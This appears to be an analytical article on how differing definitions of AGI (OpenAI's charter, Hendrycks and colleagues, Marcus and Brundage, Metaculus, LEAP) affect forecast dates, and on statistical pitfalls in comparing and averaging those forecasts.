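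The zero for storing memories matters for Astra because developers have worked around the problem by having models write notes for themselves and read them later. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman called it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in a scratchpad or in the network itself, as long as it learns and adapts as one would expect. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such substitutes. They test narrow abilities one by one because a system may get through a broader task with a compensating strategy. Astra's 99.9% will therefore impress readers who agree with Brockman more than those who agree with Hendrycks and colleagues, who will want to know how the system performs when its notes are no longer enough.

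Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills and don't claim to predict automation. Their definition covers what an educated person can usually do, not the specialised knowledge that employers pay for.

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As with Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions", it is unclear whether to count tasks, jobs or wages, and a majority of one may not be a majority of the others.

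Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition also contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on labor markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If wages for care work doubled, the same system would be further from AGI if it couldn't do care work.

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a financial stake in how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the story from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to documents that the news site *The Information* reported on in 2024, a later agreement said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. Profits are easier to check than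 intelligence, but they also depend on prices and competitors. A price war might keep a human-level system from meeting such a condition, and a popular product might meet it with only narrow abilities.

In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, so there was good reason to involve outsiders. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply.

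If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, a panel would have had to rule on the declaration. The panel no longer has this role. Under the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison and The Decoder both take this to be the end of the AGI clause. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, no panel had to rule on his statement.

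### Eight tasks out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, answered Huang by pointing to a list. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had drawn it up for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The AGI Society includes it among its tests, and reports that Marcus and Brundage regard success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. In brief, the tasks are:

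- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write short biographies without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
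- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

A system can fail only two of these tasks, and three of them call for prize-winning work, so it must succeed at at least one of those three. That makes the list far more demanding than the standard of "a well-educated adult", since hardly any adults have written a Pulitzer-worthy book.

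Astra's results are relevant to at least two of the tasks. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games quickly, but they are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also converted the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, but the task requires converting arbitrary proofs. Several of the other tasks depend on reliability, which a few good examples can't establish. Marcus made a similar point about Astra in a tentative first reaction that a forum user copied into *On Progress Toward AGI*. He called its ARC-AGI result impressive, said the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

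### Moving bars and poor proxies

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Astra's critics of moving the goalposts. Forrester had forecast that AGI would come in four stages, starting between 2026 and 2030, and it thinks Astra has reached the first. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Marcus, also complain that the criteria for AGI shift whenever AI masters something that people thought required human intellect.

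But Forrester's first stage sets a low standard for AGI. It describes a system that works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision" and can carry out related tasks over several days. The definition in OpenAI's charter includes high autonomy and the ability to do most kinds of work, and the first stage requires neither. A skeptic can therefore reject it as a definition of AGI without adopting a stricter standard than before.

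Critics respond that the tests never measured general intelligence. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 covers one part of it, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general. Johnson argues that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but can't by itself show that a system belongs to a fundamentally different category.

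This is a reasonable view of any one benchmark, but it can make it impossible to establish that AGI has arrived. Walsh also said he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but that matters only if AGI must match every human ability. Under OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms adults at most paid work could count as AGI even if it fails at many things children find easy.

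What people wrote beforehand can help show whether they later changed their standard for AGI or had used a poor proxy for it. ARC Prize said in advance that ARC-AGI-3 would not settle whether AI had reached AGI, although replacing its benchmarks as AI masters them looks like changing the standard. Marcus and Brundage fixed their ten tasks and the threshold of eight well before Astra existed. OpenAI's charter definition hasn't changed since at least March 2019. Brockman could have argued that Astra meets it, but he left the choice of definition to his listeners.

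## How to compare dates that rest on different definitions

Brockman could leave the definition of AGI to his listeners, but anyone who compares two forecast dates has to look up both definitions, and usually several other things too. These are the main forecasts, with the latest dates available for each:

| Source | Bar | Physical work? | People asked | Asked in | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
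| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes four tests | No | About 1,800 forecasters | Probably October 2026 | September 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | About mid-2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes four harder tests | Yes, a model car | About 1,900 forecasters | Probably October 2026 | November 2030 |
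| AI Futures Project | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Eli Lifland | April 2026 | About mid-2033 |
| Cotra, TAI | Automates most AI research | No | Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | Yes | 1,714 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | Beats top professionals at 90% of the tasks in every desk job | No | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
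| Hadshar, 2022 tournament | One system passes four tests | No | 32–34 superforecasters | 2022 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Yes | 774 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2116 |

Most pairs of rows differ in at least two columns, so subtracting one date from another can't show what caused the gap.

### When one bar guarantees another

Some comparisons require only logic. If anything that meets definition A must also meet definition B, then A can't be more likely than B to be met by any given date. Every future in which A is met by 2040, for example, is also one in which B is met by 2040. The median date for A therefore can't be earlier than the median for B, and the same is true of the quartiles.

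A machine that can do 99% of paid tasks can also do 90% of them, so the forecast date for 99% should not be earlier than the date for 90%. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, report medians consistent with this, at 50 years for 99% and 25 years for 90%. They also asked about one broad system that could do 90% of tasks by itself, and about many narrow systems that could do 90% between them. The broad system would also meet the 90% threshold set for the narrow systems, and its median was again later, at 32.5 years compared with 25.

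The averages of the same answers break the rule, at 61 years for the single system and 65 for the collection. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took answers above 5,000 years to mean "never" and left them out. Two more people gave such an answer for the single system than for the collection. One person who wrote 3,000 years for the collection and "never" for the single system could have caused the reversal.

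The rule applies to one person's beliefs. It also applies to a group's medians if the same people answered both questions and each followed the rule. Medians from two different groups can break it because the groups disagree.

Forecasters sometimes give inconsistent probabilities when the same event is described differently. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070. The question defined this as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. They gave a 3% chance that output would grow that much in any year by 2100, though the 30 extra years should make the probability at least as high. The experts were less consistent, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100, and the AI specialists among them gave 15% and 5%. The phrase "transformative AI" probably made the event easier to imagine than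 a growth figure did.

The bars in the main forecasts rarely guarantee one another:

| If this has happened | Must this have happened too? | What could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | FAOL | Nothing obvious |
| HLMI | Metaculus's general AI | A single system, since HLMI allows a different machine for each task |
| Metaculus's general AI | Metaculus's weakly general AI | Montezuma's Revenge, which is only on the easier list |
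| Metaculus's general AI | LEAP's AGI | The ability to do a job |
| LEAP's AGI | Metaculus's general AI | A robot |
| AI Futures Project's top-expert AI | LEAP's AGI | A low enough price, a public release and the panel's vote |

Only the first pair passes, and AI Impacts' respondents put its two dates in the wrong order, 69 years apart. The third pair is easy to get wrong because the harder list seems to contain the easier one. Hadshar similarly ranks the tournament's four tests between Metaculus's two lists. This ranking fairly reflects their difficulty, but the tournament's list also includes Montezuma's Revenge, so a system could pass Metaculus's harder list and still fail the tournament's.

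If A nearly guarantees B, a forecast of A still helps to date B, provided the forecaster estimates the exceptions. The chance of B by a given date is at least the chance of A by then minus the chance of A without B. Suppose someone sees a 40% chance of HLMI by 2045, and a 10% chance that HLMI exists by then but no single system has passed Metaculus's harder list. They should give Metaculus's general AI at least a 30% chance by 2045.

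Transformative AI has no fixed place in a ranking of these definitions, because forecasters define it differently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the term for AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. Their question closest to that definition, about half of all paid tasks, had a median of ten years, which would be 2028. The superforecasters who gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070 were forecasting an economic boom. Cotra considered HLMI a stronger condition than transformative AI, because machines could transform the world by working alongside people. But HLMI could exist for years without changing economic growth.

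### Changing one thing at a time

A few comparisons change mainly one thing and keep the rest roughly the same:

| What changes | What stays roughly the same | Gap between medians |
|---|---|---|
| **Bar:** Metaculus's easier or harder list | Website, month | 3 years |
| **Bar:** 90% or 99% of paid tasks | People, survey | 25 years |
| **Bar:** many systems or one, for 90% of tasks | People, survey | 7.5 years |
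| **People:** Kokotajlo or LEAP's experts | Bar, month | 21 years |
| **People:** superforecasters or experts in the 2022 tournament | Bar, month | 14 years |
| **People:** Kokotajlo or Lifland | Bar, month, organisation, evidence | 4 years |
| **Wording:** HLMI, asking for years or for probabilities | Bar, kind of people, month | 17 years |
| **Time:** HLMI in 2022 or 2023 | Bar, wording | 13 years |

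The two largest effects of the bar, 25 years and 7.5 years, come from a survey whose respondents saw the questions in ascending order. That order made the different bars easy to notice, but it may also have encouraged people to space out their answers. The medians for 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks were 10, 25 and 50 years, which look more like points on a scale than three separate estimates.

Metaculus's three-year gap also has problems, because the two questions have overlapping but not identical groups of forecasters, and the gap was six years as recently as October 2025.

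Kokotajlo's date is about 21 years earlier than that of LEAP's experts, even though Kokotajlo's definition requires AI to match the top experts and LEAP's requires it to beat only the 90th percentile. Definitions could explain this gap only if LEAP's additional conditions took two decades to meet. But a company with AI as good as the best experts would have strong reasons to sell it, and the panelists could hardly ignore it for that long. Most of the gap must therefore come from different expectations about AI.

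The 2022 tournament allows a cleaner test. Its forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, when Metaculus's medians were 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for general AI. If the tournament's list is between the two in difficulty, its dates should have been between 2028 and 2040. The experts gave 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. On that assumption, who answered and how must have added at least six years to the experts' date and at least twenty to the superforecasters'.

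Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same definition and the same model, but their medians have stayed about four years apart. In the comments on AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that the gap wasn't closing even as the dates got nearer, and Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". They differ partly because Kokotajlo mostly accepts the model's date for an Automated Coder, while Lifland adds time for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

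Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although individual forecasts varied widely.

The effect of wording seems to be proportional. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, asking for years instead of probabilities halved the forecast time until HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that dates were 57% closer in the same comparison. If that proportion holds for nearer events, wording would shift their dates by far fewer years. For example, someone who says "four years" in one form might say "eight" in the other.

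When a forecast was made can matter a great deal, even within one autumn. In June 2026 Metaculus's median for general AI was February 2033, and a reader commenting on a post by AI Futures Project (2026) saw the same date on 4 September. The latest listing gives November 2030. If that listing is from July, the median moved 27 months earlier and then returned to February 2033 by September, which seems unlikely. If it is from late October, the median moved 27 months earlier in less than two months, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

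These gaps can't be added together, because how much a stricter bar moves the date depends on who is forecasting. In April 2026, Kokotajlo put an Automated Coder in mid-2028 and top-expert AI about a year later. Lifland put the same two milestones about three years apart, in mid-2030 and mid-2033. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development should expect it to pass many bars in quick succession, while those who expect slow progress will put decades between them. This may be why a stricter bar moved the date by three years on Metaculus in 2026 and by 25 years among conference attendees in 2018.

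### Is most of the disagreement about definitions?

Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions and targets cause "much apparent disagreement" about AGI dates, but not all of it. They add that people in the same organisation with the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Kokotajlo and Lifland are a mild example of the last point, and the larger gaps between groups also support it. The claim about "much" of the disagreement is harder to assess because it depends on how one classifies the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, which Sarma and colleagues cite as evidence. The two written definitions differ, but not in a way that could justify a gap in that direction. The survey can't show whether respondents imagined different events, which would make the gap loosely about definitions, or imagined the same event and were led to different answers by the questions.

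Excluding the 2116 date and counting only forecasts made in 2026, the medians run from 2027 to 2050. Within that range, who makes the forecast seems to matter at least as much as which definition they use. The medians for Metaculus's two definitions are three years apart, while those of Kokotajlo and LEAP's experts are about 21 years apart on similar definitions.

Definitions matter much more when one forecast is about technology and the other about the economy. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as a substitute for labor, and 3.8% to a year of explosive growth. The second probability is less than a third of the first, and differences between people can't explain the gap because the same people gave both. Sarma and colleagues' claim is therefore convincing when we compare a computer scientist's date with an economist's, but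 overstated when both dates are about what AI can do.

Agreeing on a definition would leave other disputes unresolved. Sarma and colleagues identify three: whether current methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, how quickly capable AI will spread through the economy, and how much AI will speed up AI research. Epoch AI describes another, between Lifland and Ege Erdil, over what benchmark scores show.

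### A median that holds only if AGI comes this century

To compare LEAP's date of 2050 with a forecast that doesn't assume AGI before 2100, one has to multiply each probability by the experts' 80% chance that the assumption holds:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

A straight line between the overall chances for 2050 and 2065 reaches 50% halfway, which puts the unconditional median in about 2057. The true curve probably rises a little faster just after 2050 than just before 2065, because the experts assign less probability to later years. That would make the median slightly earlier, perhaps by a year.

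A larger uncertainty comes from using medians for the whole group. The expert with the median probability need not be the expert with the median date. Here are three invented experts:

| | AGI before 2100 | Median year if so | Chance by 2050 if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 2040 | 70% | 35% |
| Expert B | 80% | 2060 | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 90% | 2050 | 50% | 45% |
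| **Group median** | **80%** | **2050** | **50%** | **35%** |

The group's medians are 80% and 2050, like LEAP's. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that a median year of 2050 implies gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the median of the experts' own overall chances is 35%, and with other experts that median could be higher than 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute could remove this uncertainty by multiplying each panelist's numbers before taking the median.

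Other sources need different corrections. Metaculus's medians already allow for AGI never arriving, but the curves that AI Impacts fits to its survey answers always reach 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same kind of curve, warn that this is "strictly speaking of course not true", since respondents may think that HLMI will never exist. This assumption affects the far end of the curve more than the median.

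### Adding two medians

Metaculus's forecasts seem to put superintelligence before general AI. Adding the median wait of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, which is ten months before the median date for general AI.

Adding the median waits between events can understate the median total wait. Suppose that two events follow one another and that each wait is equally likely to last one, two or six years. Each wait has a median of two years, so adding the medians gives four. But if the waits are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years. The median total is seven. Each wait can be much longer than its median but only a little shorter, and one long wait is enough to make the total long.

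Both of Metaculus's forecasts are skewed toward longer waits. The quartiles for weakly general AI are September 2026 and November 2029, and those for the wait from then until superintelligence are about eight months and almost ten years. If the two waits are independent, fitting a lognormal distribution to each pair of quartiles gives a median total around the end of 2031. That is about two years later than the simple sum and about a year after the forecast date for general AI, so the apparent contradiction disappears.

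The two waits are unlikely to be fully independent, because AI progress slow enough to delay weakly general AI will probably also delay superintelligence. Adding the medians is correct if the waits move together perfectly, so that a longer first wait always comes with a longer second one. The median date for superintelligence therefore probably lies between January 2030 and the end of 2031, if forecasters on the two questions share the same views.

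The definitions could also explain some of the difference. The definition of general AI requires a robot that can build a model car, and someone has to demonstrate the system or vouch for it. A superintelligent program might exist before anyone has connected it to suitable hardware and tested it on the model car. A ten-month delay is plausible, but it would be strange if nobody tried a superintelligence on a robot for several years.

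The two questions also have different respondents. Only 357 people have forecast the wait until superintelligence, and Metaculus's weighting gives roughly the newest 25 of them half the influence. If those 25 expect faster progress than the people who set the date for general AI, adding the wait to that date will give too early a result, even if everyone is consistent. The published medians aren't enough to calculate the size of this effect. But the error from adding medians could be more than twice the ten-month discrepancy, so the discrepancy need not mean that anyone on Metaculus believes superintelligence will come first.

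### Dashboards that combine sources

Some public dashboards merge several forecasts into one date for AGI. In May 2026, one by Goodheart Labs combined forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Manifold and Kalshi into a median of 2031, with an 80% probability that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2043.

Averaging usually helps when several people estimate the same thing, because their mistakes partly cancel out. It doesn't help in this way when the forecasts are for different events.

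A better argument for averaging across definitions is that people who ask when AGI will arrive often don't know which definition they mean. Someone who thinks Metaculus's harder list and LEAP's definition describe what they care about equally well can reasonably give each a weight of one half. They should then average the probabilities for each year, not the dates. Averaging the medians of November 2030 and 2057 gives about 2044. Averaging the probabilities gives a 50% chance by about 2040, because Metaculus's forecasters give their event a nearly 80% chance of happening by then and LEAP's experts give theirs just over 20%.

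The weights in such an average should reflect how well each definition matches what the reader cares about. Epoch AI instead weighted the forecasts in its table by how much its staff trusted them, which makes sense only if the forecasts concern roughly the same event. It also averaged formal models and personal judgments separately, using probabilities for the models and odds for the judgments. Epoch AI warns that its combined dates depend on the weights, and even more on the method of averaging.

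Even a well-weighted average hides the most important information. "50% by 2040" sounds like moderate uncertainty about one event, but in this example it combines one event that is likely by then with another that is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging the forecasts and recommend looking at the beliefs about technology that produce the different dates.

A dashboard of forecasts is more useful for following changes than for finding a date. If its questions stay the same and most of the predicted dates move earlier, forecasters have probably become more optimistic about AI. But the forecasts aren't fully independent. Kokotajlo, for example, set one of the main inputs to his model partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, so a dashboard that included all three would count some judgments more than once.

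A combined date can also move later because AI has advanced. The average of Metaculus's two current medians is about April 2029. If a system met the easier question's criteria tomorrow and the dashboard dropped that question after it resolved, the average would jump 19 months, to November 2030.

### Steps for a forecaster

Suppose someone wants to know whether Metaculus's forecasters and LEAP's experts really disagree about AI. The quoted dates, November 2030 and 2050, are about 19 years apart.

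1. **Name the event.** A person choosing a career in accounting needs to know when AI could do accountants' work. Someone planning a factory also needs to know about robots. Neither of them needs a date for "AGI".

2. **Match the bars.** Write down which conditions appear in one definition and not in the other, and which way each should move the date. Metaculus requires a robot, which should make its date later. LEAP requires success in every desk job, which should make its date later still if jobs are harder than tests. LEAP is the closer match for the accountant, and neither bar guarantees the other.

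3. **Align the dates of asking.** LEAP's experts answered in April and May 2026. Metaculus's median for general AI was September 2032 in March and February 2033 in June, so the end of 2032 is a fairer comparison than November 2030.

4. **Convert conditional dates.** LEAP's 2050 becomes about 2057, and the gap grows to roughly 25 years. Some conditions are harder to remove. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. The project gives no probability for that, so readers have to supply their own before comparing its dates with Metaculus's.

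5. **Compare whole distributions.** Groups with similar medians can disagree about the long run. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the four groups' medians for a 50% chance of HLMI were at most ten years apart, but their medians for a 90% chance ranged from 2065 to 2093. The reverse can also happen, when medians differ widely but the curves mostly overlap. That isn't the case here. In Metaculus's latest listing the chance of general AI reaches 75% in October 2036, while LEAP's experts don't reach an overall chance of 25% until about 2042. Metaculus's upper quartile was probably somewhat later in the spring, but the two groups' expectations would still have had little in common.

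6. **Ask one group about several bars.** The Forecasting Research Institute could show its panel Metaculus's harder list next to its own definition of AGI and ask for a date for each. It should put both on the same page, because people seem to adjust for a bar mainly when they can see another one, and it should ask half of the panel for years and the other half for probabilities. If the experts put Metaculus's list in the 2040s, then most of the 25 years comes from different views about AI. If they put it in the early 2030s, the two groups agree about the tests, and the experts simply expect it to take decades to get from passing them to doing every desk job.
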